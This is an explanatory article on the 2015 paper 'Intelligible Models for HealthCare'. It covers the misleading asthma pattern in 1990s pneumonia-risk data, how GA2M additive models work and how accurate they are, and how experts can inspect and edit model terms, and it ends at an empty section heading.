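# The 2015 paper "Intelligible Models for HealthCare" on pneumonia risk and hospital readmission

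## The 1990s pneumonia study and why asthma seemed to protect patients

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, which Rich Caruana, Yin Lou and colleagues presented at the data mining conference KDD in 2015, covers predicting whether a patient with pneumonia will die and whether a patient who leaves hospital will be back within 30 days. For both, it uses a GA2M, a model that adds up one curve per patient feature and a heat map for some pairs of features, so a doctor can inspect every part of it. The pneumonia model had learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma. Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger to someone with pneumonia, so a hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent home patients who needed hospital care.

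Caruana had seen the same pattern about twenty years earlier, as a graduate student on a project that compared many kinds of prediction model. Some of the models were intelligible, meaning that a person can read their workings directly. One was logistic regression, the standard method in medical studies, which gives each feature a weight. A negative weight on asthma means that asthma lowers the predicted risk. Others were black boxes, such as the project's neural network, which had about 600 weights. The effect of asthma on a prediction was spread over many of those weights and mixed with the effects of the other features.

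Researchers often compare such models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who lived. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The asthma problem depends on what would have happened to the same patients under different care, which AUC does not measure because it depends only on the order of the patients.

### The project and its data

The Cost-Effective HealthCare project at the University of Pittsburgh aimed to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. It brought together clinicians from the Pneumonia PORT, a large study of pneumonia outcomes, with machine-learning researchers from Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995), Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues described the aim as a model that physicians could consult when unsure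 about home treatment, ideally one that needed only a few findings and was simple enough to work out on paper.

Pneumonia led to more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987, at a cost of over $3 billion, according to *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997). Besides saving money, treating mild cases at home would be more comfortable for most patients and would avoid exposing those with weak immune systems to other infections in the hospital.

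The data came from a commercial database that MediQual had built to compare death rates between hospitals. It covered inpatients at 78 hospitals in 23 states between July 1987 and December 1988. The researchers selected 14,199 adults with pneumonia who had come from home or a nursing home. They excluded people with HIV and people who had been in hospital during the previous week. Clinical experts picked 46 features with a known or suspected link to death: age, sex, ten chronic conditions including asthma, vital signs, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. Of these patients, 1,542 (10.86%) died. The researchers trained their models on 9,847 patients and kept 4,352 for testing.

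The database used the same code, zero, for a normal value and for a value missing from the medical record. A zero for asthma could therefore mean either that the patient didn't have asthma or that the chart had no information about it. Each measurement was the most abnormal one from the first 48 hours in hospital, so for some patients it was taken after the decision to admit them. Ambrosino and colleagues thought that an emergency physician would typically have all the features available. But in *FeatureBoost*, a later paper, O'Sullivan, Langford and colleagues, including Caruana, counted 30 features from before admission and 35 from inside the hospital in their version of the data, and noted that models trained on both did poorly for patients not yet admitted.

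### How well the models predicted

Overall accuracy is a bad measure when nine patients in ten survive. One of Ambrosino and colleagues' rule-based models classified 89.9% of the test patients correctly by labeling 98.9% of them low risk, but almost 10% of those "low-risk" patients died. The clinicians wanted a death rate near 1% in this group, so the researchers made the program weigh a death among the low-risk patients 30 times as heavily as a needless "high risk" label. The resulting model was far more useful, even though its overall accuracy was only 44.6%. It put 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients in the low-risk group, and 15 of those 1,521 died.

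Cooper and colleagues used the same idea in their 1997 comparison of eight methods, which included logistic regression, a neural network, a rule learner, a nearest-neighbour method and several kinds of probabilistic model. For each method, they took the patients the model rated safest, from the safest 10% up to the safest 60%, and counted how many had died. At every level, the error rates were within one percentage point of each other. When about 30% of patients were predicted to survive, fewer than 1.5% of that group died under any model. Because the differences were so small, the researchers estimated how large a test set they would need to reliably distinguish logistic regression from each of the other methods. The estimates ranged from 27,419 patients to more than 2.5 million.

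On these data, the neural network had no clear lead on the measure the clinicians cared about, but its advantage was clearer in other work. Caruana, Baluja and Mitchell (1995) developed two training methods that improved neural networks on a pneumonia risk problem by 10 to 50%. One trained the network to rank patients by risk, whereas the usual method pushes each prediction towards "lived" or "died". The other trained it to predict related outcomes, such as length of stay, at the same time. A follow-up study, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), combined the two methods on newer data from 2,287 patients treated either in hospital or at home between 1991 and 1994. It reported an AUC of 0.863 for the network and 0.774 for logistic regression.

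In 2015, Caruana and colleagues cited that gap (rounded to 0.86 and 0.77) as evidence of how much accuracy the project gave up by avoiding neural networks. The gap probably overstates the loss. The logistic regression scored 0.829 when trained on 800 patients but did worse when trained on all 1,601, a drop the 2005 researchers tentatively attributed to how they had selected its variables. A rule learner scored 0.851 in the same test, not significantly below the network. On the older set of 14,199 patients, the network's lead over logistic regression was about 0.02, according to the 2015 paper.

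### The asthma rule

Caruana and colleagues describe a rule learner, a program that searched for statements of the form "if a patient has these features, predict this outcome". On one of the pneumonia datasets, it produced the rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. In a longer account, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), Caruana recalls taking the rule to the doctors at the next project meeting. After thinking it over, they said it was probably a true pattern in the data.

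They gave two reasons why pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others. People with asthma watch their breathing, so they notice trouble early and reach a doctor sooner. Hospitals also treat them as high-risk patients and send them straight to intensive care, which works so well that fewer of them die. Because of this low death rate, the model wrongly rates them as being in little danger.

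Because the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, the researchers concluded that the neural network, trained on the same records, must have learned it too. They knew ways to fix that fault, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients, but they worried about other patterns the network might have learned that the rules had not revealed. In the paper's example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, which might lead the network to recommend sending them home. Since nobody could inspect the network to check, the team decided to go forward only with intelligible models such as logistic regression, even at lower AUC. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but a person could see the negative weight and change it.

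### From a true pattern to a dangerous rule

An example with invented numbers shows how the harm would come about. Take 1,000 asthmatic patients and 1,000 others, all with pneumonia that looks mild, and suppose that these are the deaths each group would suffer in each place:

| Invented group of 1,000 patients | Deaths if all stay in hospital | Deaths if all go home |
|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 8 | 60 |
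| Without asthma | 15 | 18 |

Hospital records contain only the middle column. A model that learns from them will estimate the risk at 0.8% for asthmatic patients and 1.5% for the rest, and both figures are correct. If a hospital then adopts the clinicians' limit of 1%, it will send the asthmatic patients home and admit the others, and 60 + 15 = 75 people will die. If it instead admitted the asthmatic patients and sent the others home, it would use the same number of beds and 8 + 18 = 26 people would die.

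Testing the model on held-out patients would not reveal the problem, because those patients come from the same hospitals and received the same care. More data of the same kind would not help either.

The records let a model estimate P(death in hospital | features) for the sort of patient whom doctors admit. The admission decision depends on the difference between that probability and P(death at home | features). The asthma rule correctly describes the first probability, but it becomes dangerous when someone takes it to describe the second. Caruana made the same point in 2017 with the example of an insurer setting aside money for future care. The insurer wants to know who will survive given the care people actually receive, so the asthma pattern improves its model.

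The project's researchers acknowledged this gap in print. Ambrosino and colleagues wrote in 1995 that a model built from these data had actually learned the risk of inpatient death, so they renamed its two outputs "low risk" and "high risk." In 1997, Cooper and colleagues stated their assumption that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home, and called it a pragmatic necessity. The ideal data would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital, but they judged such a trial unethical because it would send home some severely ill people who would have done better in hospital. They proposed instead to randomly assign some doctors to receive the decision aid and others to work without it, and to see whether more patients could stay at home without coming to harm.

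If the doctors were right about asthma, it is a counterexample to the assumption, and probably not the only one. In a 2024 interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana described a hospital that gives every patient with a certain heart condition a daily baby aspirin. If the staff always follow this policy, the records contain no untreated patients, so no analysis of them can determine what the risk would have been without the drug.

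The newer data partly filled the gap because they included people who had stayed at home. The 2005 study also changed the outcome it predicted to "dire outcomes", which meant death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for reasons such as respiratory failure. The researchers chose this because doctors worry about more than death. The change also has a benefit they do not discuss. A patient whom intensive care rescues from respiratory failure now counts as having a bad outcome, so good treatment hides less of the danger. The network recommended home treatment for 394 test patients, and the study's cost estimates still assumed, as before, that the 132 of them who had actually been in hospital would have fared the same at home.

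### How far the records support the story

Neither the 1995 nor the 1997 paper prints the asthma rule. Both list asthma among the features, and both illustrate the rule learner with harmless examples, such as a rule that patients under 23 with enough oxygen in the blood will survive. The silence is weak evidence against the story. The rule-based models in the 1997 paper contained about 200 rules each on average, and the authors had no reason to print them all. (The size also qualifies the claim that these models were easy to read. A person could read any one rule, but the prediction for a patient came from a weighted vote among all the rules that applied.)

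There is better evidence for the association between asthma and survival than for what happened at the meeting. When Caruana and colleagues trained their GA2M on the same 14,199 patients, asthma again had a negative risk score. They also thank two leaders of the original project, the physician Michael Fine and the computer scientist Gregory Cooper, for help with the pneumonia data and model.

The claim about the neural network is less secure. "Intelligible Models for HealthCare" calls it certain that the network had learned the asthma pattern. This is probably true, since the network received all 46 features, but the paper reports no check. Researchers could test it by switching the asthma input from "no" to "yes" for each test patient and seeing whether the predicted risk falls. O'Sullivan and colleagues used a similar procedure in *FeatureBoost*, replacing one feature at a time with random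 values to measure how much a model relied on it. Switching the input would answer the question about asthma, and the test could be repeated for all 46 features in an afternoon. It would reveal much less about patterns that involve several features together, so the worry about unknown faults mostly remains for those patterns.

Some evidence from the time supports the account of why the team turned away from neural networks. Cooper and colleagues wrote in 1997 that being black boxes was a weakness of these networks, because it is hard to inspect what they have learned or to add medical knowledge that the training data lack. The 2005 paper, which Caruana also co-wrote, is more favorable to neural networks. It presents one as the best model found, estimates that following its advice in emergency departments could save about 1.5 billion dollars a year, and concludes that researchers should seek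 the highest possible predictive performance. The two positions are compatible in principle, since the 2005 study was retrospective and called its own estimates preliminary. But the 2005 paper gives no indication that the same project had judged neural networks too risky for patients.

### Other explanations for the asthma pattern

The doctors' explanation is the least supported part of the story. "Intelligible Models for HealthCare" states as fact that asthmatic patients usually went directly to intensive care and that this care lowered their death rate. In Caruana's 2017 version, the doctors said that such patients were "probably" admitted at once, "or possibly even" to intensive care. This was an informed judgement by people who knew the hospitals, but nobody tested it in either account. The study's own variables were not enough to test it, because the 46 features don't include treatments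 or intensive care admissions.

Hospital admission itself cannot explain why patients with asthma did better than the rest in these data, because all 14,199 patients were admitted. The advantage must come from something that differed among inpatients, whether how quickly they got care, how intensive that care was, or what kind of patient was admitted.

This last possibility is a serious alternative explanation. If doctors consider asthma dangerous, they will admit asthmatic patients with pneumonia so mild that they would send anyone else home. The asthmatic inpatients will then be less ill on average and die less often, even if their treatment is no better than other patients'. A model that also includes breathing rate, blood oxygen and other measurements will correct for some of this difference, but only roughly, because normal and missing values are indistinguishable.

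Age is another possible explanation, if the asthmatic patients were younger than the others. It could account for the original rule, which mentions only asthma. It does less to explain the GA2M's result, because that model has a separate term for age and still gave asthma a negative score. The model also uses a count of chronic conditions that includes asthma, so a patient with asthma alone receives the asthma score plus the score for having one condition. The asthma score therefore partly measures how asthma compares with the other conditions counted, and a negative value need not mean that an asthmatic patient is at lower risk than a healthy one.

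Medicines might also have contributed. Many people with asthma take steroids, which reduce inflammation and could conceivably protect them once pneumonia sets in, but the dataset has no information on drugs. Incomplete records could also have made asthma look safer than it was. If charts were more often incomplete for patients who arrived close to death, some asthmatic patients who died would appear in the data as non-asthmatic.

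These explanations have different implications for sending asthmatic patients home. If intensive care produced the low death rate, sending them home removes their protection and could be very harmful, as in the invented table. If doctors were admitting milder cases, many of those patients might have done well at home, and the model's error would be smaller. If the patients' regular steroids protected them, that protection would continue at home. Whichever explanation is correct, the team did not know the risk at home, so its decision to keep an unreadable model away from patients was sound. But the 2015 paper's stronger claim, that asthmatic patients "have much higher risk (if not hospitalized)", depends on the treatment explanation being correct or on separate evidence about asthmatic patients outside hospital. To separate the explanations, a study would have to compare asthmatic patients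 with others of the same age and severity on arrival, and record what drugs they were taking and who went to intensive care.

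## How the GA2M works and how well it predicted

The weight on asthma is easy to see in logistic regression because the whole model is one weighted sum:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Each x is a feature, each β is a weight and p is the predicted probability of death. The left side is the log odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. Because each feature has only one weight, its effect on the log odds is a straight line. Ten more years of age add the same amount at 30 as at 80, and the model cannot represent both very low and very high temperatures as dangerous. Medical experts on the 1990s project got around this by splitting each measurement into ranges, such as ages 55–63 and 64–68, so that each range could have its own weight.

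A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces each straight line with a curve whose shape comes from the data:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

A GAM's prediction is still a sum, so a person can plot each curve and read what a given age or temperature contributes. But a GAM cannot represent an interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on another. In the pneumonia data, risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest. A GAM has a single age curve and adds a fixed score for cancer, so it cannot produce both patterns.

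The GA2M adds terms for some pairs of features:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The second sum includes only the selected pairs of features. Each pair's heat map has one feature on each axis and shows the score as color. The model excludes interactions among three or more features because they can't be drawn as a single flat picture.

### Training the curves and choosing the pairs

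Statisticians usually fit GAMs with splines, which are smooth curves joined from simpler pieces. Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012), in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, tried small decision trees instead. All curves start flat at zero. The program calculates how far the current model's predictions are from each patient's outcome, then fits a tiny tree that predicts those errors from one feature, such as age. A tree with three leaves divides the age range into three stretches and gives each its own value. The program adds these steps to the age curve and cycles through the features in this way until accuracy on held-out data stops improving. This procedure, called boosting, builds each curve from many small steps, so a curve can bend gently or jump.

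Trees with two to four leaves worked best, since larger ones fitted noise. Bagging, which trains the model on many random resamples of the data and averages the results, reduced the noise further. Across eleven real datasets, the best version had about 5% less error than spline GAMs. Random forests, which average many large trees and can use any interaction, had about 16% less error than spline GAMs.

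Lou, Caruana and colleagues introduced the GA2M in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (2013) to close that gap. Training has two stages. The first fits the best GAM it can and then freezes the curves. The second searches for pairs of features that explain the remaining error. With 46 features there are 1,035 possible pairs, and fitting a full heat map for each would be slow, so a method called FAST roughly tests each pair. It makes one cut on each feature, which divides the patients into four groups, and predicts the average remaining error within each group. FAST tries many positions for the cuts and ranks the pair by how much error the best position removes.

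Cross-validation, which means training on part of the data and testing on the rest, then determines how many of the top pairs to keep. The pneumonia model has 10 pairs, for a total of 56 terms.

In the 2013 tests on ten datasets, adding pairwise interactions to GAMs closed most of the accuracy gap with random forests. With the GAM's error set to 1, the GA2M's error averaged 0.84 on regression tasks and 0.81 on classification tasks, compared with 0.83 and 0.79 for random forests. A larger gap remained on a letter-recognition task, where the GAM misclassified 17.8% of cases, the GA2M 8.6% and the random forest 6.2%.

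### Reading a risk score

The number that a term gives for a patient is its risk score, in log odds. Training shifts every term so that its average score across the training patients is zero, so a positive score means more risk than average and a negative score means less. To get a prediction, one adds all the scores to the baseline β₀ and converts the total:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

Caruana and colleagues put the baseline at about −2.2 for both of their problems, which corresponds to a risk of 10%.

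In the pneumonia model, the score for age is flat at about −0.27 from 18 to 50. It rises slowly until about 66, crosses zero near 70, reaches +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86, and then levels off. Take an invented patient who is 86 and has a temperature above 41.5°C, which adds about 1 point, and suppose that all the other scores cancel out. The total is −2.2 + 0.35 + 1.0 = −0.85, so the predicted risk of death is 30%. The same sum for other patients gives:

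| Invented patient | Age 45 | Age 86 |
|---|---|---|
| No fever | 7.8% | 13.6% |
| Temperature above 41.5°C | 18.7% | 29.9% |

The difference in age adds 0.62 points in both rows, which multiplies the odds by about 1.9. But it raises the probability by nearly twice as many percentage points for the patients with fever. A term's graph therefore shows a fixed effect on the odds, while the term's effect on the probability depends on the patient's other scores.

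The age curve also has small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that changes in activity and insurance at retirement might explain the first. They find the second harder to explain. Doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, or the jump may be due to chance in the sample. They can ask these questions because the graph shows each score with an error bar, based on how much the score varied over 100 rounds of bagging. They think a dip above age 100 is probably noise, because the data include few patients that old.

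### The accuracy results

The 2015 paper compares five methods by AUC on both tasks. LogitBoost is an older boosting method.

| Method | Pneumonia death | 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forests | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |

On pneumonia, the GA2M had the highest AUC of the models tested. On readmission, it trailed LogitBoost by 0.0002 before rounding, and both were far ahead of logistic regression. Adding pairwise interactions to the plain GAM raised AUC by only about 0.003 to 0.004 on each task.

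The 1990s neural network beat logistic regression by about 0.02. The text cites the table for this lead, but the table doesn't include a neural network. Adding 0.02 to logistic regression's score of 0.843 gives about 0.863, slightly above the GA2M. If the two comparisons used similar logistic regressions, the GA2M recovered about three-quarters of the accuracy that the 1990s team gave up by rejecting the network, and the claim that it predicts best holds only among the five methods in the table.

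The table also gives no error margins. If patients in the pneumonia test set died at the same rate as in the full data, the set contains about 470 deaths, and a standard approximation gives each AUC a standard error of about 0.01. The differences between models are more certain because all the models were scored on the same patients, but the GA2M's lead of 0.008 over LogitBoost could still be partly luck. The readmission test set is much larger, with a standard error near 0.003, so the GA2M's lead of 0.03 over logistic regression is very unlikely to be luck.

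Much of the GA2M's advantage over logistic regression on pneumonia seems to come from how it handles continuous measurements. The logistic regression in the table used the experts' ranges. When Caruana and colleagues gave a GA2M the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01, which is most of its lead.

### Predicting who returns to hospital

US hospitals lose money if unusually many of their patients are readmitted within 30 days. A high readmission rate may mean a hospital treated patients badly, discharged them too early, gave them poor instructions or failed to follow up. A model that identifies patients likely to return could help staff decide who needs more attention before or after leaving.

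For readmission, Caruana and colleagues trained on 195,901 patients from a large hospital in 2011–2012 and tested on 100,823 from 2013. This was a more realistic test than a random split because a hospital would also apply its model to later patients. Each patient had 3,956 features, including lab results, summaries of doctors' notes and details of earlier stays. Of these patients, 8.91% were readmitted within 30 days. The finished GA2M had 4,456 terms, which implies 500 pairs of features in addition to the individual features. Training took two to three days on ten computers and used 10 rounds of bagging, compared with 100 for the pneumonia model.

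Age mattered much less for readmission than for pneumonia. Its score never rose above about +0.03, even past age 90. Newborns up to two months old scored −0.04, probably because hospitals don't send babies home if they seem at risk. The best predictors were counts of recent hospital visits. A few outpatient visits raised the predicted risk, but 100 to 200 in a year lowered it. Many patients with that number of visits were on dialysis and already getting regular care.

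With thousands of terms, the authors did not try to present the whole model. They explained predictions for three patients, sorting the terms for each one from the score that raised risk most to the score that lowered it most. The top six were:

| | Patient 1 (93% risk) | Patient 2 (93% risk) | Patient 3 (9% risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inpatient visits ever: 0.31 | Prednisone: 0.33 | Endometrial carcinoma: 0.07 |
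| 2 | Inpatient visits, last 12 months: 0.30 | Etoposide: 0.31 | Malignant adenomatous neoplasm: 0.03 |
| 3 | Inpatient visits, last 6 months: 0.28 | Mesna: 0.25 | Clonazepam: 0.03 |
| 4 | Inpatient visits, last 3 months: 0.21 | Doxorubicin: 0.25 | Hematocrit test: 0.03 |
| 5 | Amoxicillin: 0.20 | Dexamethasone: 0.21 | Intraductal carcinoma of breast: 0.02 |
| 6 | Verapamil: 0.19 | Ondansetron: 0.18 | Outpatient visits ever: 0.02 |
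| Sum | 1.49 | 1.54 | 0.20 |

Patient 1 had been an inpatient 40 times, 19 of them in the past year. The two drugs at the bottom of the list suggest a stubborn infection and heart disease. Patient 2 had received steroids, chemotherapy drugs and an anti-nausea drug, which the authors interpret as a sign of aggressive treatment for a cancer that might not be responding. Patient 3 was typical, and no single term had much effect. The authors stress that a human expert inferred these explanations, since the model has learned only that large doses of certain drugs are associated with readmission.

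"Intelligible Models for HealthCare" also says that patient 2's six terms triple the odds of readmission, but they add 1.54 to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by about 4.7 (e^1.54). From a baseline of 8.91%, they would raise the risk to only about 31%. Terms that the figure leaves out add more than three further points to the log odds, bringing the predicted risk to 93%. The six terms therefore account for less than a third of the total increase in log odds.

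### Whether anyone can read 4,456 terms

Caruana and colleagues call the readmission model "surprisingly intelligible" despite its size. That description is fair when the model is applied to a single patient. They report that often fewer than 100 terms matter for each patient, and a doctor could go through those in order of importance.

The claim of intelligibility is much weaker for the model as a whole. Lou and colleagues conceded in 2012 that even linear models lose intelligibility with hundreds of terms, and "Intelligible Models for HealthCare" accepts that experts cannot carefully examine every term of a very large model. Reading 4,456 terms at one minute per graph would take about 74 hours. The paper proposes sorting terms by their importance to the whole model, for example by how much each improves AUC or by the largest score it can give any patient. Sorting helps a reader find the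 terms that affect accuracy most, but a term that endangers a small group of patients may rank low on some of these measures.

The per-patient lists have a similar weakness. They start with the terms that raise predicted risk most, so a term that lowers it, like the one for asthma, would be at the bottom. A doctor who read only the top six terms would miss it, even though the terms that lower predicted risk matter at least as much for safety.

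Overlapping features are another difficulty. Patient 1's four visit counts largely record the same hospital stays, and training has divided their effect among four curves, so someone who read only the three-month curve would underestimate how much recent stays affect the prediction. Labels can mislead too. "Intelligible Models for HealthCare" describes patient 3's "malignant adenomatous neoplasm" as a benign tumor, so even the researchers could not rely on a term's name for its meaning.

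### How the accuracy claim has held up

Most later users have met the GA2M as the explainable boosting machine (EBM). Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released it as part of a free software package and said it could match many black-box models. Early comparisons supported this claim. Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg (2021), in *NODE-GAM*, tested nine models on eight datasets. On one set of intensive-care records, the EBM with pairs had an AUC of 0.848, compared with 0.844 for the boosted-tree program XGBoost and 0.854 for random forests, with standard deviations around 0.012. The EBM did less well on bicycle rentals, where adding pairs cut its error from 100 to 50, but a neural model with no limit on interactions reached 36.

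EBMs have done less well in larger tests. The benchmark *TabArena* (2025) compared models on 51 datasets using Elo ratings, a chess system in which the gap between two ratings implies how often one side should win. In June 2025, with each model tuned and several versions of it combined, the EBM scored 1292. The boosted-tree programs LightGBM and CatBoost scored 1532 and 1489, and the neural network RealMLP scored 1569. A gap of 240 points means that LightGBM should beat the EBM on about four datasets in five. However, Elo does not measure the size of each win, and a win by 0.001 AUC may not matter to a hospital.

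The accuracy gap between EBMs and less intelligible models can be tiny on health data. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, predicted past heart attacks among 442,067 people in a US survey. The EBM and XGBoost both had an AUC of 0.8430, against 0.8439 for CatBoost and 0.8432 for a neural network. But logistic regression reached 0.8405, so complexity of any kind improved AUC little on these data, which made them an easy test for the EBM. The choice of features mattered far more, since removing two that reflected an existing heart diagnosis lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05.

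The same study included TabICL, a foundation model for tables. Such a model is trained once, usually on millions of artificial tables, and then makes predictions for a new table using its labeled rows as input, without further training. TabICL scored 0.8440 but took 1,154 seconds to process 88,413 people, while the EBM took 0.1 seconds.

On general benchmarks, foundation models have now overtaken boosted trees too. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces TabArena's Elo ratings from October 2026, in which the best foundation model scores 1957 and the best tuned boosted trees score 1410. Elo ratings depend on which models take part, so these figures can't be compared with those from 2025. *Seldon TFM family* (Neuralk-AI Research Team, 2026) describes the same order on the November leaderboard. The 2015 finding that a GA2M predicts about as well as the best black-box models therefore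 still holds for some medical tables, but no longer for tabular data in general.

Small datasets may be another exception, at least against boosted trees. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which Caruana co-wrote, ranked six models on regression problems with fewer than 2,000 rows and 10 features. The foundation model TabPFN had the best average rank, 1.6, followed by the EBM at about 2.3 and XGBoost at 3.3. The researchers used TabPFN to choose this EBM's interactions, which generally led to better predictions than using FAST. Their method can also pick groups of three features, which would improve some predictions but could not be shown on the flat heat maps that made the GA2M readable.

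## Other misleading patterns and the proposal to edit the model

Caruana and colleagues found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, like asthma, lowered the predicted risk of death in the pneumonia GA2M. The 1990s project had missed both patterns, which supports its researchers' fear that the neural network had faults nobody knew about.

### Lung disease, chest pain and heart disease

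Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause as for asthma, which is that these patients may get earlier and more aggressive care. They would remove or edit the two terms only if further investigation confirmed this. In 2017, Caruana added heart disease to the list. He assumed much the same explanation, adding that heart disease patients already have doctors, but he reported no test of it.

The explanation fits chest pain poorly if the pain is taken as a sign of heart trouble. The only chest-pain feature in the 1997 study by Cooper and colleagues is pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia itself can cause. Such pain might still send people to a doctor early, but the records could also produce the pattern without any difference in care. A confused or barely conscious patient cannot report pain, and the database stored missing information as "no", so the group without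 chest pain may include some of the sickest patients.

The heart disease pattern seems to conflict with the pneumonia severity index, a points system that helps doctors decide whom to treat at home. *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997) derived the index from 14,199 adult inpatients, exactly the number in the Pittsburgh data, so these are almost certainly the same people. Yet the index adds 10 points of risk for congestive heart failure, according to Wang, Willis and Yih's *The pneumonia severity index*. In their own data on 34,720 patients from 2009 to 2018, 8.0% of those with heart failure died in hospital, compared with 4.9% overall.

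Both results could be right. Cooper and colleagues list heart failure separately from ischemic heart disease, in which the heart gets too little blood, and Caruana did not say which he meant. The model's count of chronic conditions also complicates interpretation, as it did for asthma, because a patient with heart failure could get a negative score for heart failure and a larger positive one for the count. The count cannot explain the chest-pain score, because chest pain is not among the ten conditions counted.

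For chronic lung disease, a later scoring rule offers some support for the treatment explanation. *A prediction rule for severe adverse events in all inpatients* used data on 1,334 pneumonia inpatients and counted death, use of a ventilator, and use of drugs to support blood pressure as bad outcomes. On that measure, chronic lung disease added a point of risk. One would expect this if intensive treatment saves many of these patients, but the rule comes from different hospitals and patients, so it is only suggestive.

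### Unmeasured values and very old patients

Other odd curves came from how the database stored its values. It recorded heart rate as zero for 91% of patients, because zero meant either normal or missing. The risk curve is high at 10 to 30 beats per minute and again at 125 to 200, but no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Caruana and colleagues discovered this gap because the graph looked strange. If the model were used, a nurse who entered a patient's actual heart rate of 80 would get a score based on no data, and would have to enter zero instead.

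A value of zero for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues took this as a sign that doctors do not order the test for patients who look healthy. But normal results were also stored as zero, so many of these patients may have been tested.

Even the feature names need checking. The 2015 list includes diastolic blood pressure, where the 1997 list has systolic. A reading of 60 is normal for diastolic pressure but dangerously low for systolic, so a doctor cannot judge the curve without knowing which label is correct.

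The drop in risk above age 100, which is probably noise, also appears in other kinds of model. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2021), in *GAM Changer*, found it in a random forest and in XGBoost, where it was harder to see. In their GAM, patients over 100 had about the same risk score as people 30 years younger.

### How the repair works

To repair the model, an expert looks for a term that contradicts medical knowledge or reflects past treatment, then sets it to zero or redraws it, for example by giving asthma a positive score. The other terms stay the same, so no retraining is needed.

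Take an invented patient with asthma whose scores, including the baseline, add up to −1.9. Suppose that asthma contributes −0.3 of this:

| Version of the model | Asthma score | Total | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | −0.3 | −1.9 | 13% |
| Term set to zero | 0 | −1.6 | 17% |
| Term redrawn | +0.3 | −1.3 | 21% |

Setting a term to zero barely changes the average prediction, because each term's scores average zero across the training patients. If 10% of them have asthma and score −0.3, the other 90% must score about +0.03. Removing the term raises the first group by 0.3 and lowers the second by 0.03, which leaves the average total score unchanged. The average probability may move slightly, because probability is not linear in log odds. But if the expert redraws the term instead, raising the asthma score to +0.3 and leaving everyone else at +0.03, the average prediction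 goes up unless the expert also lowers the baseline.

### Why suspect features should stay in during training

Caruana and colleagues mention deleting asthma from the data before training as one way to repair a neural network. Another is to record every asthmatic patient as having died, which they note would confuse care with death. In *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana (2017) instead advised keeping suspect features in the data and editing their terms after training.

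His reason is that other features can stand in for the missing one. For example, wheezing is among the 46 features and is common in people with asthma. Without an asthma term, the training program can still reduce the model's errors by giving wheezing a lower score. Nobody sees the problem because there is no longer a graph for asthma, and patients who wheeze for other reasons also get the lower score. With asthma in the data, the asthma term captures more of the effect, and an expert can remove it there.

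In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2021), Chang, Tan and colleagues found a related problem in data on whether criminal defendants reoffend. They compared a standard EBM, which takes each feature in turn, with a version that always picks the most useful feature next. The second version showed almost no effect of race, though the two were about equally accurate. A reader could have concluded from it that race did not matter, but correlated features may have absorbed its effect.

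Keeping the feature also lets people with different aims share one trained model. The insurer in Caruana's example could use the pneumonia model unedited, while a hospital deciding whom to admit would need the edited version.

### What an edit leaves uncorrected

Caruana and colleagues proposed these repairs but did not test an edited model on patients or measure whether it led to better decisions. The main difficulty is that setting the asthma score to zero does not estimate the risk asthmatic patients would face at home. In the earlier invented example, their risk was 0.8% in hospital and 6% at home. Removing a score of −0.3 would raise the prediction from 0.8% to only 1.1%. To reach 6%, an expert would have to add about 2.1 points to the original score, and could not get that number from the hospital records. Removing the score would put these patients just over the clinicians' 1% limit,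 but an asthmatic patient with a somewhat lower starting risk would still be sent home.

Part of the effect can also remain elsewhere in the model. If asthma appears in one of the ten pairs, that pair's heat map needs checking too. Caruana and colleagues show five of the ten, none of which involves asthma. In his 2017 slides, Caruana pointed out that scores can be moved between a main term and its pairs without changing any prediction. Someone could therefore flatten the asthma curve and move the same scores into a heat map, which he called cheating. The GA2M reduces this risk by fitting the single-feature curves first.

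Correlated features are harder to deal with. Even when asthma is included in training, the scores for wheezing and chronic lung disease may reflect some of the benefit of the care that asthma patients receive. An expert who sets the asthma score to zero leaves those other scores unchanged. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) instead suggests adding a feature closely tied to asthma and retraining, which might make the asthma score positive.

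### GAM Changer and disagreements between editors

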